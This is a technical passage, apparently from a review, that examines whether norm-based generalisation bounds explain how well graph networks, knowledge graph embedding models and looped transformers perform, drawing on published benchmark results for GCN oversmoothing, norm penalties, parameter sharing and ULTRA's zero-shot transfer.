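The theorem covers graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which treat all edges as the same relation. Each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. The average gives less weight to neighbours with many connections.

Four nodes in a ring start with the numbers 4, 2, 0 and 2. Each layer replaces a node's number with the plain average of that number and those of its two neighbours. The first node moves to (4 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.67 and the third to (2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.33, while the other two stay at 2. The first node was 2 above the mean and is now 0.67 above it. Each further layer cuts this difference to a third, unless the weight offsets the reduction. The table shows the ring after two layers for four weights.

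| Weight in each layer | Mean of the four nodes | First node's distance from the mean | Distance as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.89 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.56 | 1/9 |

The difference shrinks if the weight is below 3 and grows if it is above 3. In general, let σ be the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, and let λ be the factor by which averaging shrinks the most persistent difference (one third in the ring). Oono and Suzuki proved that after L layers the differences are at most (σλ)^L times their initial size. If σλ is below 1, they vanish exponentially with depth, and nodes that have the same number of neighbours and belong to the same connected part of the graph end up with the same vector, whatever their features were.

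The threshold for σ is 1/λ. It rises as a graph gets denser because averaging then mixes the nodes faster. For a random graph that links each pair of nodes with 10% probability, Oono and Suzuki's formula gives a threshold of at least 1.24 with 10,000 nodes and at least 3.6 with 100,000, each with 95% probability.

Shrinking the weights reduces the encoder's contribution to the generalisation bound, but it also reduces, by the same factor, this theorem's limit on the differences that the encoder can pass on. In a model with a two-layer encoder and a distance decoder, halving every matrix divides both the encoder's contribution and Oono and Suzuki's limit by four.

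However, small differences do not necessarily cause wrong predictions. In the last column of the table, the first node's distance is one ninth of the mean for every weight, so a final layer with larger weights could restore the scale. The theorem limits absolute differences, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether training finds those larger weights.

### Larger weights did better on citation graphs

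Oono and Suzuki tested their theory on citation graphs, where the task is to assign each paper to a subject. The Cora graph has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, and its threshold is 1.004. To get a wider range to test, they added 2,495 random links, which raised the threshold to 1.11. They then trained networks with weight matrices scaled to a spectral norm of 1, 1.05, 3 or 10, and networks with unscaled weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Always guessing the most common subject would score 30.2%.

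| Layers | Norm 1 | Norm 1.05 | Norm 3 | Norm 10 | No scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 32.6 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 40.7 | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| 9 | 26.1 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 44.3 | 31.9 |

Below the threshold, networks with three or more layers did about as well as guessing. The largest norm gave the best accuracy at every depth. In 11 of 12 comparisons on three other graphs with added links, networks of up to seven layers were more accurate with a norm of 10 than without scaling, though a few differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

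Weight normalisation improved accuracy in Oono and Suzuki's experiments, but probably by making the weights larger. A square matrix drawn from the default distribution of the software library they used has a spectral norm of about 2. If they started from that default, scaling the spectral norm to 10 made the weights about five times larger. For a layer with 100 units, the Frobenius norm would rise from about 10 to 50. The bound of Lee and colleagues increases with this norm, so the scaling that worked best makes the bound looser.

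The experiment is weaker evidence about a norm constraint that holds throughout training. Oono and Suzuki describe the scaling as a step at initialisation and mention no later rescaling, so the norms could have drifted during training.

Their theorem may also explain only part of the result. On this graph λ is 0.90, so with a norm of 1 the theorem guarantees that three layers remove 26% of the differences. Most differences fade faster than the most persistent one, but short training could also explain the result. Each run made between 10 and 100 updates with a learning rate of at most 0.01, so with the Adam optimiser a weight could move by only about 1 in total. A three-layer network scaled to norm 1 starts with outputs 1,000 times smaller than the same network scaled to norm 10, and its final layer had little time to compensate.

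Oono and Suzuki also made a measurement that avoids the problem of scale. For each network on this version of Cora, they divided the part of the output that distinguishes nodes by the part that carries almost no such information. The logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy, or 0.83 without the one-layer networks. They caution that the norm was also correlated with accuracy, so the ratio may not be the cause.

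Oono and Suzuki also expected very large weights to hurt performance by widening the generalisation gap, and they conjectured a "sweet spot" between weights that are too small and too large. Their experiments reached only the lower side of it, since the largest norm they tried, 10, usually worked best.

### Fewer layers and mean aggregation

The bound of Lee and colleagues also favours encoders with few layers, but results on the four citation graphs support this only in part. With a norm of 10, three layers gave higher accuracy than one on three of the graphs, by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell beyond three layers on all four.

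That later fall does not confirm the bound's explanation. The bound predicts a wider gap between training and test performance in deeper networks, but a network that gives every node nearly the same vector has hardly any gap, because it does equally badly on training and test nodes. Depth also does less harm in other designs. Oono and Suzuki mention graph networks with as many as 56 layers that performed well with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

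The bound also supports mean aggregation, which removes information about counts. Suppose one director has made a single film and another has made 50, and all the films have similar vectors. Averaging gives both directors almost the same message. Whether it improves predictions as well as the generalisation gap therefore depends on how useful the count is for the facts being predicted. A prolific director, for example, is probably more likely to have won an award.

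### Penalties on embeddings

For knowledge graph embeddings, the most direct evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without a norm penalty. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank for the correct entity, so a correct entity ranked fourth scores 0.25.

*Duality-Induced Regularizer for Tensor Factorization Based Knowledge Graph Completion* introduced a penalty called DURA and compared it with the squared Frobenius penalty and N3 on three models that multiply embeddings (CP, RESCAL and ComplEx). ComplEx is a relative of DistMult that uses complex numbers so that it can represent relations with a direction. The test sets were WN18RR (relations between words), FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10 (a larger general graph). The Frobenius results for CP and ComplEx come from earlier experiments by Lacroix and colleagues.

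| Model | Penalty | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP | none | 0.438 | 0.333 | 0.567 |
| CP | Frobenius | 0.460 | 0.340 | 0.540 |
| CP | N3 | 0.470 | 0.354 | 0.577 |
| CP | DURA | 0.478 | 0.367 | 0.579 |
| ComplEx | none | 0.460 | 0.346 | 0.573 |
| ComplEx | Frobenius | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.570 |
| ComplEx | N3 | 0.489 | 0.366 | 0.577 |
| ComplEx | DURA | 0.491 | 0.371 | 0.584 |
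| RESCAL | none | 0.455 | 0.353 | 0.566 |
| RESCAL | Frobenius | 0.397 | 0.323 | 0.474 |
| RESCAL | DURA | 0.498 | 0.368 | 0.579 |

N3 and DURA raised the MRR in every case. The Frobenius penalty, which acts most directly on the norm in the bound, lowered it in five of the nine cases. RESCAL's MRR fell sharply, by up to 0.092 on YAGO3-10. A sufficiently weak penalty would have left RESCAL almost unchanged, so the strengths tried were probably all too high. Even so, a smaller Frobenius norm does not guarantee better predictions.

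DURA also penalises squared lengths, but it works for a different reason from the one in the bound. Take the earlier DistMult example, in which Capital_Of turns the head Washington_DC into (1.2, 0.8, 0). The tail USA, (0.6, 0, 0.8), scores 0.72. A tail of (0.6, 0, 8) would score the same, because the third entry of the transformed head is zero. Entities with the same score can therefore lie far apart. The squared distance between the transformed head and the tail is

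(squared length of transformed head) + (squared length of tail) − 2 × score.

Training already raises the scores of true triples, so adding the two squared lengths to the loss pulls the tail towards the transformed head. The squared distance is 1.64 for USA and 65 for the other tail. DURA also includes the corresponding terms for heads.

The penalty pulls the vectors of a question's correct answers close together. If tigers and lions are both tails of (felid, include), their vectors become similar, and a model trained on the fact that tigers are mammals can predict that lions are too. The bound has no term for whether similar entities have similar vectors.

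DURA also makes embeddings easier to compress. On FB15k-237, the DURA paper found that CP trained with DURA still outperformed an unmodified CP trained with N3 after 70% of the DURA model's entity entries were set to zero. A bound based on file size would be tighter for such a model, even if the largest Frobenius norm hardly changed.

If penalties work by limiting overfitting, they should help most where data are scarce. DURA's gains over no penalty roughly follow this pattern. They range from 0.031 to 0.043 on WN18RR, which has 86,835 training triples, and from 0.015 to 0.034 on FB15k-237, which has 272,115. On YAGO3-10, with just over a million, they are only 0.011 to 0.013. But YAGO3-10 has about 9 triples per entity and FB15k-237 about 19, so by that measure YAGO3-10 should gain more than FB15k-237. The paper reports no training accuracy, which would show directly how much of each gain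 came from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

### Other choices matter more than the penalty

The choice of penalty affects accuracy much less than other decisions do. Lacroix and colleagues compared N3 with the Frobenius penalty using very large embeddings. Their ComplEx model had 2,000 complex numbers per entity. For FB15k-237, that is about 58 million real numbers, or more than 200 per training triple. N3 scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher on the three harder test sets and tied with the Frobenius penalty on the two easier ones.

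They also added a reversed copy of each relation, with its own parameters, so that questions about heads become questions about tails. On FB15k, this raised CP's MRR from 0.46 to 0.86. Changing optimisation settings such as the batch size could shift results by up to 0.1. Lacroix and colleagues concluded that a careful choice of penalty is not crucial for CP, though N3 gives small, consistent gains on harder data.

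Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, searched much more widely. They trained RESCAL, TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE (a convolutional model) on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, trying about 200 combinations of settings for each model and dataset (60 for TransE). The settings included the loss function, optimiser, embedding size and type of penalty, if any. A second search then fine-tuned the numerical settings of the best combination.

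With suitable settings, ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.348 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.247 in the first published result. This gain of 0.101 is about five times what N3 added to ComplEx in the DURA comparison. The best ComplEx model in the search used a cross-entropy loss and an N3-type penalty. The best one with a different loss scored 0.038 lower on validation data, while the best one with a different penalty, or none, scored only 0.003 lower. These models also differ in other settings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the loss or the penalty.

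The winning penalties were often too weak to matter. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the final strength of the entity penalty was 6.7 × 10⁻⁹. If all 3.7 million entries in the entity vectors were 1, their cubes multiplied by this strength would add only 0.025 to the loss. For DistMult the figure would be 0.005. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, probably accounted for most of the reduction in overfitting. The final ComplEx model dropped 50% of entity entries and 23% of relation entries.

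RESCAL is consistent with this on FB15k-237, where its best model used dropout but no norm penalty and scored 0.357 on test data, higher than the other four models. On WN18RR, however, the best RESCAL model used a penalty. The search capped the penalty strength at 10⁻⁵, so these results don't show whether a strong penalty would help once the other settings are good. Lacroix and colleagues tried zero and strengths from 0.001 to 0.5.

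A strong penalty may be most useful for large embeddings. On FB15k-237, ComplEx with N3 and 2,000 complex numbers per entity reached an MRR of 0.370, higher than anything Ruffinelli and colleagues obtained with sizes of up to 512. The advantage mostly disappears on WN18RR, where they found a ComplEx model of size 100 that matched the large model's MRR of 0.490.

### Entity vectors of length one

Ruffinelli and colleagues also searched over whether to apply TransE's unit-length rule, separately for entities and relations. On both datasets, the best TransE model applied it to neither.

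This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same combination of settings, out of 60, won on both datasets. About a quarter of the combinations have both switches off, so one of these would win about one time in four even if the rule had no effect.

There is a better reason to expect the rule to hurt here, and it lies in the loss function. The winning model used cross-entropy, which turns distances into probabilities and rewards the model for giving the correct tail a high one. For each true triple, the search supplied 56 wrong tails. If all entity vectors have length one, the distances of two candidate tails can differ by at most 2, as in the earlier argument about TransE. The correct tail can then receive a probability of at most

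1 / (1 + 56 × e⁻²) = 0.117.

A model could rank every triple perfectly and still have a high loss, so training would keep adjusting triples that were already right. The norm constraint closed a loophole in TransE's original margin loss, but with cross-entropy it needs at least an extra factor that scales up the distances. A bound that depends only on norms doesn't reflect this difference between the two losses.

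A vector's length can also carry information. HAKE, another distance model, represents an entity's level in a hierarchy by the size of its vector's entries, so forcing all vectors to the same length would erase much of what it learns. In the results listed in the DURA paper, HAKE had a higher MRR than RotatE on all three test sets: 0.497 against 0.476 on WN18RR, 0.346 against 0.338 on FB15k-237, and 0.546 against 0.495 on YAGO3-10. RotatE also leaves entity lengths free, so the comparison supports HAKE's use of length but does not measure how much accuracy a constraint would lose.

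### Transformers with a limit on sensitivity

Tight norm constraints have been tested at a larger scale in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with a cap on a rescaled spectral norm of every weight matrix. These caps give a Lipschitz bound, a proved limit on how many times larger a change in the output can be than the change in the input that caused it. Norm-based generalisation bounds use products of norms similar to those in the Lipschitz bound.

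Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. The table shows how often they predicted the correct token on validation text.

| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
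| None (standard transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The tight limit cut accuracy by almost half. Newhouse and colleagues matched the standard model only by loosening the limit so far that it gave no useful guarantee and by training on four times as much text.

The loose caps still stabilised training. The constrained models trained stably without layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside a standard transformer, while the same architecture with neither caps nor layer normalisation diverged. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with a cap of 16 and 148,480 in the standard one. The capped model's internal values were thus far smaller than its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ would allow.

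On smaller tasks, constrained models could still achieve good accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 image classifiers both reached about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound lost less accuracy when Newhouse and colleagues altered the images to mislead it. It was also less confident on unaltered images, so part of the reduction in its norm was probably matched by smaller margins.

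A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. The best loss in the search was 1.20, with a bound of about 6, which fits the idea that an intermediate limit works best. An unconstrained model from an earlier project had a loss of 1.47, but it differed in size and optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues note that it may not have been carefully tuned.

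The effect of a norm constraint depends on the optimiser. Newhouse and colleagues obtained both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds with Muon than with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Muon limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate, so weight decay caps the spectral norm of the weight matrix, whereas AdamW does not guarantee such a cap. With a decay strength of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02 under Muon, a matrix of norm 10 loses 0.02 to decay at each step and gains at most 0.02 from the update, so its norm cannot rise above 10.

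A smaller gap could also help the embedding models more than the large language model. The transformer had about five training tokens for every parameter, so it could probably memorise little of its data, and a tight cap mainly prevented it from fitting the text. ComplEx with 2,000 complex numbers per entity has over 200 parameters for every training triple of FB15k-237. The gap can then account for much of the error, so a penalty could improve predictions more.

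## What parameter sharing does to accuracy

The bound of Lee and colleagues gets smaller as the number of learned matrices decreases. If that is why sharing works, models that share more parameters should predict better, especially for relations with few triples. In published comparisons, however, models with very different amounts of sharing often have almost the same accuracy.

### Basis and block decomposition in R-GCN

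Schlichtkrull and colleagues used validation data to choose settings for each dataset. The table shows the scheme they used for link prediction on each dataset and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the DistMult decoder with and without the encoder.

| Dataset | Scheme in the encoder | DistMult alone | With encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 5-by-5 blocks, two layers | 0.191 | 0.248 |
| FB15k | two bases, one layer | 0.634 | 0.651 |
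| WN18 | two bases, one layer | 0.813 | 0.814 |

The largest gain came with block decomposition, which shares no parameters between relations. This is weak evidence against sharing, because many test triples in FB15k and WN18 reverse a training triple, so an encoder can add little. The paper also gives no link prediction scores for separate matrices, or for the scheme that did worse on each dataset. But FB15k's 1,345 relations require 2,690 relation matrices per layer, and an encoder with only two bases still improved slightly on DistMult.

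For entity classification, by contrast, block decomposition did not improve results. The researchers chose between no decomposition and basis decomposition with 10, 20, 30 or 40 bases.

| Dataset | Relation matrices per layer | Bases chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AIFB (a research institute) | 90 | none |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 46 | 30 |
| BGS (rocks) | 206 | 40 |
| AM (museum objects) | 266 | 40 |

Validation thus favoured mild sharing or none. On BGS and AM, the selected number of bases was the largest tried, so even more might have done better. Memory may have limited the choice on AM. With one-hot inputs for 1.67 million entities and layers 10 wide, separate matrices would have 4.4 billion entries. With their gradients and the Adam optimiser's running averages, they would take about 71 gigabytes, and the machines had 64.

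Thanapalasingam and colleagues reproduced the accuracy on all four datasets to within 0.4 percentage points. They could not reproduce the link prediction result on WN18, where their R-GCN with basis decomposition reached an MRR of 0.749 instead of 0.814. They suspect that their settings differed from the original ones, which were not all available. If settings alone caused this difference of 0.065, their effect would be larger than any gain in the first table.

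Thanapalasingam and colleagues also tested e-RGCN, their classifier with diagonal relation matrices. Its first layer learns one embedding per entity, shared by all relations, and the whole model has 8% of R-GCN's parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on AM, 1.0 on BGS, 2.4 on MUTAG and 6.4 on AIFB. The biggest loss was on AIFB, the dataset for which the original R-GCN researchers had chosen no bases and which Thanapalasingam and colleagues describe as not prone to overfitting.

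### CompGCN and the number of basis vectors

Vashishth and colleagues compared several encoders on FB15k-237 with the same three decoders. One encoder, D-GCN, has a matrix for each direction and adds a learned offset for each relation. The table gives the MRR.

| Encoder | What each relation has of its own | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.294 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
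| D-GCN | an offset | 0.299 | 0.321 | 0.344 |
| WGCN | one number per layer | 0.267 | 0.324 | 0.344 |
| R-GCN with bases | a few coefficients per layer | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.342 |
| CompGCN, multiplication | a vector per direction | 0.337 | 0.338 | 0.353 |
| CompGCN, 50 basis vectors | 50 coefficients per direction | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

With DistMult and ConvE, the first three encoders are within 0.003 of one another. WGCN can only strengthen or weaken each relation's messages, yet it does as well as R-GCN. It is also slightly better at classifying entities, scoring 77.9% against 73.2% on MUTAG and 90.2% against 89.3% on AM. The encoder apparently needs very few parameters specific to each relation.

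CompGCN is more accurate with every decoder, although it gives each relation more parameters of its own than WGCN or R-GCN with bases. Vashishth and colleagues attribute its advantage to learning entity and relation vectors jointly, so the accuracy probably comes from how the encoder uses its parameters rather than from how few it has.

Sharing the relation vectors themselves saved parameters but did not raise accuracy. With 50 basis vectors, the MRR was 0.002 to 0.007 below that of CompGCN with separate vectors, depending on the decoder and on the operation that combines entities with relations. With 100, it was within 1% of the full model's MRR. The small loss is worth accepting when memory is limited. But if separate vectors were causing serious overfitting, we would expect sharing to raise accuracy.

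### Rare relations

Schlichtkrull and colleagues expected basis decomposition to reduce overfitting on rare relations, which is consistent with the multi-task theory in the earlier section. Testing this requires separate accuracy figures for rare and common relations, with and without sharing. Their paper splits results only by the number of neighbours an entity has. On FB15k, R-GCN did better than DistMult for entities with many neighbours, where the encoder has more context. But an entity can have many neighbours through common relations, so this split gives little evidence about accuracy on rare ones.

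An experiment by Vashishth and colleagues comes closer to testing whether sharing mainly helps rare relations. They cut FB15k-237 down to its most frequent relations and compared CompGCN with five shared basis vectors against CompGCN with a separate vector for each relation. The shared version kept more than 99% of the separate version's MRR on the graphs with only the 10 or 25 most frequent relations, and 97.2% with all 237. If sharing mainly helped rare relations, its relative performance should have improved as these were added. But the five vectors also had to represent many more relations, and most test triples involve frequent relations, so the average could hide a gain on the rare ones.

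### Relation matrices left at random values

If the number of learned matrices is central to R-GCN's performance, an encoder with none should behave very differently. Degraeve, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022), in *R-GCN*, built such an encoder. They drew a random matrix for each relation and a random vector for each entity, passed messages as usual, and trained only the classifier or decoder that received the resulting vectors.

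One version adds a second set of features. For each position in the vector, these features record the share of an entity's neighbours with a positive number there. The table gives accuracy in per cent on nine entity classification datasets.

| Dataset | Trained R-GCN | Random | Random with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | 96.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AM | 89.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| BGS | 86.2 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
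| MUTAG | 72.5 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| AMPLUS | 83.8 | 76.9 | 84.5 |
| DBLP | 68.5 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| DMG777K | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| DMGFULL | 57.5 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| MDGENRE | 67.3 | 65.1 | 67.2 |

The random encoder won on five of the nine with the extra features and on two without them, so part of its success comes from information that the trained R-GCN did not receive. It also produced vectors of length 256 to 1,024, compared with 10 to 16 for the trained network, and passed them to CatBoost, a strong classifier based on decision trees.

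For link prediction on FB15k-237, the random encoder reached an MRR of 0.238, against 0.248 for the trained R-GCN. This comparison needs even more care because Degraeve and colleagues used random vectors of length 32,000, compressed them to 8,192 and put a trained three-layer network before the DistMult decoder. If its layers are fully connected, that network has about 25 million weights, more than twice as many as the original R-GCN, even counting the original's entity vectors. Degraeve and colleagues also took the trained R-GCN's score from the 2017 paper instead of rerunning the model. In the comparison by Vashishth and colleagues, a trained R-GCN with the same decoder reached 0.324, while DistMult without an encoder reached 0.241. The random encoder therefore came close only to an early, weak version of R-GCN.

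Even so, the result fits poorly with an explanation based on the number of matrices. A matrix fixed before training adds nothing to the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound, so only the decoder's matrices would count. If the number of learned matrices drives performance, going from hundreds of learned relation matrices in the encoder to none should change accuracy a great deal, but on several datasets it changed accuracy by only a point or two.

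Each relation still had its own random matrix, so the experiment does not show that relations can do without separate treatment. Training may simply adjust how much each relation counts. On AM, the trained R-GCN had learned to weaken the messages of many relations. When Degraeve and colleagues deleted those relations, along with entities that had few neighbours, the random encoder's accuracy rose to 91.3%, above that of the trained network. Adjusting how much each relation counts takes only one number per relation, which WGCN has.

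### Accuracy without message passing

*Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2022) replaced the message-passing encoder with a simple network that transforms each entity's vector without using information from its neighbours. This removed the encoder's relation matrices but left the decoder and training loss unchanged.

The loss can compare each true triple with a few wrong answers or with every other entity in the graph. The table gives the MRR for both versions of R-GCN with a DistMult decoder, and for CompGCN with ConvE.

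| Model | Wrong answers per triple | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 10 | 0.296 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| Simple network | 10 | 0.291 | 0.440 | 0.275 |
| R-GCN | all | 0.334 | 0.445 | 0.346 |
| Simple network | all | 0.334 | 0.433 | 0.328 |
| CompGCN | all | 0.355 | 0.472 | 0.381 |
| Simple network | all | 0.355 | 0.473 | 0.381 |

Message passing made a difference of at most 0.018 in this table, and CompGCN gained nothing measurable from it. The loss mattered far more, as CompGCN's MRR on WN18RR fell from 0.472 to 0.329 when it was trained against ten wrong answers per triple instead of all of them. The decoder mattered too. When R-GCN used ConvE instead of DistMult on WN18RR, the share of questions where it ranked the right entity first fell from 38.6% to 17.4%. When Li and colleagues had the encoders pass messages over a randomly generated graph, accuracy stayed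 comparable.

This result can be reconciled with that of Degraeve and colleagues, who concluded that R-GCN owes its success to message passing and not to learned weights. The two studies differ in where the model stores information about entities. Li and colleagues trained the entity vectors, which can absorb information about an entity's neighbours because those neighbours appear in its training triples. Degraeve and colleagues froze the entity vectors at random values, so all information about the graph had to come through messages.

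The simple network also helps explain why sharing among relation matrices has so little effect on accuracy. If a model is equally accurate with no relation matrices in its encoder, it hardly matters whether the encoder uses two bases or hundreds of separate matrices. R-GCN's sharing schemes reduce the number of parameters in a part of the model that contributes little when the entity vectors are trained.

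### One set of parameters for every graph

Li and colleagues did not test networks that use paths between entities, such as NBFNet, on which ULTRA builds. ULTRA has no entity vectors to train, so it depends on message passing. It is also the strongest case for parameter sharing, because it has no parameters for any particular relation and still makes useful predictions on graphs it was not trained on.

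Galkin and colleagues found that ULTRA's zero-shot predictions, made without any training on the target graph, were often as good as or better than those of models trained on it. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) gives the sizes of the graphs in this test as 1,000 to 120,000 entities.

How strong ULTRA looks depends on the measure. The best models trained on the graphs HM 1k, 3k and 5k ranked the right answer in the top ten against 50 wrong answers 62.5%, 37.5% and 39.9% of the time. Galkin and colleagues report that ULTRA reached 79.6%, 71.7% and 69.4% without training on those graphs. When it had to rank the right answer against every entity, its MRR on the same graphs was between 0.034 and 0.059, too low to be of much practical use.

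Several models have since refined the design. TRIX, MOTIF and Gamma change how the network compares relations, while Flock replaces messages with random walks. Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, collected their published zero-shot scores on 25 graphs and reran ULTRA. The table gives the average MRR.

| Model | 12 graphs with new entities | 13 graphs with new entities and relations |
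|---|---|---|
| ULTRA, published | 0.549 | 0.352 |
| ULTRA, run again | 0.522 | 0.345 |
| MOTIF | 0.557 | 0.335 |
| Gamma | 0.558 | 0.353 |
| TRIX | 0.579 | 0.353 |
| Flock | 0.580 | 0.344 |

The successors improved on ULTRA where only the entities were new. Where the relations were also new, none gained more than 0.002, which is less than the difference between the two ULTRA rows. Leaving out relation-specific parameters does not by itself guarantee high accuracy. *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces Sigil, which also has no relation-specific parameters, but ULTRA beat it on seven of the eight Freebase and Wikidata graphs with new relations.

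Pradel also tested how much specialised architecture such transfer needs. He turned every fact into a node, with links to its head, its tail and a node for its relation. Every knowledge graph then has the same six kinds of link, so ordinary graph networks can process any of them without relation-specific parameters. He trained five such networks for 30 minutes each on a single graph of 4,245 triples, about 1/130 of ULTRA's training data. The best, an attention network, averaged 0.356 on 40 new graphs, compared with 0.373 for ULTRA in the same test.

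R-GCN, which gives each of the six kinds of link its own matrices, came last with 0.238. GraphSAGE treats all six kinds the same and reached 0.293. This is some evidence for sharing, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

Fine-tuning continues training on the target graph, adjusting the shared parameters without adding any for individual relations. *A Prompt-Based Knowledge Graph Foundation Model for Universal In-Context Reasoning* reports results on 14 graphs, where fine-tuning raised ULTRA's MRR on nine and lowered it on five. The average rose from 0.282 to 0.364, but more than half of that increase came from one graph, Metafam, where the MRR went from 0.238 to 0.997. Fine-tuning raised the average MRR of KG-ICL, the paper's own model, from 0.316 to 0.385 on the same graphs.

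A small amount of data from the new graph does not always help, however. In *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation*, Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) kept ULTRA frozen and gave its scores to a general predictor for tables, along with statistics about the target graph and labelled examples from it. The predictor did worse than ULTRA alone on 48 of 57 graphs. Its average difference from ULTRA was −0.035 when every graph counted equally and +0.006 when every family of related graphs did.

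### Why the bound cannot explain transfer

The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover ULTRA's zero-shot predictions, and the difficulty goes deeper than a missing assumption. A model that has never trained on a graph has had no chance to overfit it. Suppose we hide 10,000 labelled triples, drawn at random from a new graph, and test ULTRA on them. Its weights were fixed beforehand, so with 95% probability the error rate on all the triples they came from exceeds the rate on these 10,000 by at most

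√( ln 20 / (2 × 10,000) ) = 0.012.

This limit doesn't depend on the norms or number of matrices. It would be equally small for a version of ULTRA with random weights, which would predict badly. The gap on the new graph is close to zero for both models, so it can't explain why only the trained one is accurate. An explanation would have to show why rules learned on three graphs suit a fourth.

The multi-task theorem of Maurer and colleagues covers tasks absent from training. But if each graph counts as one task, the term that accounts for the chance that the bound fails is already 3.4 for ULTRA's three training graphs, which is too large for the bound to be informative. The theorem also implies that adding more graphs should help, but Pradel reports that Galkin and colleagues saw performance level off beyond three.

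PAC-Bayes is more useful for a fine-tuned model because the analyst can centre the prior on the pre-trained weights, which do not depend on the target graph. The divergence then measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. ULTRA is a much better candidate for a useful bound than R-GCN because it has under 200,000 parameters, all shared across relations. Such a bound would be tighter with more sharing and smaller changes to the weights, but not with smaller norms.

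### When unlike relations share

Results on Metafam also show that sharing can reduce accuracy. The same network, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.238 with the weights it had learned from other graphs and 0.997 after fine-tuning. The network could represent Metafam's relations, so its poor zero-shot score came from weights that suited other graphs better.

MOTIF, which compares relations through larger patterns than ULTRA does, shows a similar result on a smaller scale, and neither model is better on every graph. In the results of *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025), MOTIF's zero-shot MRR was higher than ULTRA's on nine of 23 graphs with new relations, lower on 12 and equal on two. It reached 0.344 on Metafam, but on NL-75, a graph from the NELL collection, it scored 0.314 against ULTRA's 0.368.

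Shared rules can also fail on structures that were absent from training. Pradel's attention network scored only 0.106 on one graph, FBNELL, because five of its entities appear in no recorded fact. No messages reach these entities, so their vectors never change. The network happened to score this unchanged vector above every other candidate, so the five entities took the top five places for nearly every question. Pradel estimates that this lowered MRR by 0.38.

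The result was starker on relational databases, where sharing carried over to unfamiliar relations only when the training data were varied enough. Pradel treated the links between tables in a database of Formula 1 races as relations and tested whether his models could predict them. The models trained on one small knowledge graph never placed the right driver or constructor among their top ten predictions. A model of the same family trained on three larger graphs did so 78% to 100% of the time on the four links to drivers and constructors in the qualifying and results tables.

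Within a single graph, the evidence of harm is milder. When Vashishth and colleagues compared encoders, adding WGCN to TransE lowered the MRR from 0.294 to 0.267 and raised the mean rank of the correct entity from 357 to 1,520. R-GCN with bases also lowered the MRR, to 0.281. D-GCN did not, although it also has no relation-specific matrices, so the amount of sharing can't fully explain the drop. Because these experiments change the treatment of all relations at once, they don't show which relations lose accuracy. Testing that would require training the same relation alone, with similar relations, and with dissimilar ones.

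### Layers that language models use more than once

Looped language models test parameter sharing on a larger scale. They run some of their layers several times with the same weights. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) gives an example with 20 layers of computation. Two layers run once at the start, four run four times each in the middle, and two run once at the end. The model stores eight layers instead of 20, which is 0.40 times the parameters, but each training step takes almost as much compute as it would without sharing.

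This sharing reduces the number of learned matrices by a factor of 2.5 and the norm term in a bound like that of Lee and colleagues by a factor of about 1.6. The powers of the norm stay the same because an input still passes through 20 matrices.

Whether looping helps depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With the same number of parameters and the same data, looping lowers the loss, according to the work that *UpLoop* (2026) reviews, but the looped model runs more layers and uses more computation. When both models run the same number of layers, and model size and amount of data are optimised, more looping raises the loss. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) similarly reports that looped models predict text less well than ordinary ones with equal computation, though they reason well. On artificial reasoning tasks, a model that ran a few layers repeatedly came close to one that ran the same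 total number of layers, all separate.

Adding loops after pre-training also gives mixed results. *There Is No Free Loop* cites an experiment on the Qwen3 models in which a fixed number of loops did worse at equal computation, while letting the number vary helped.

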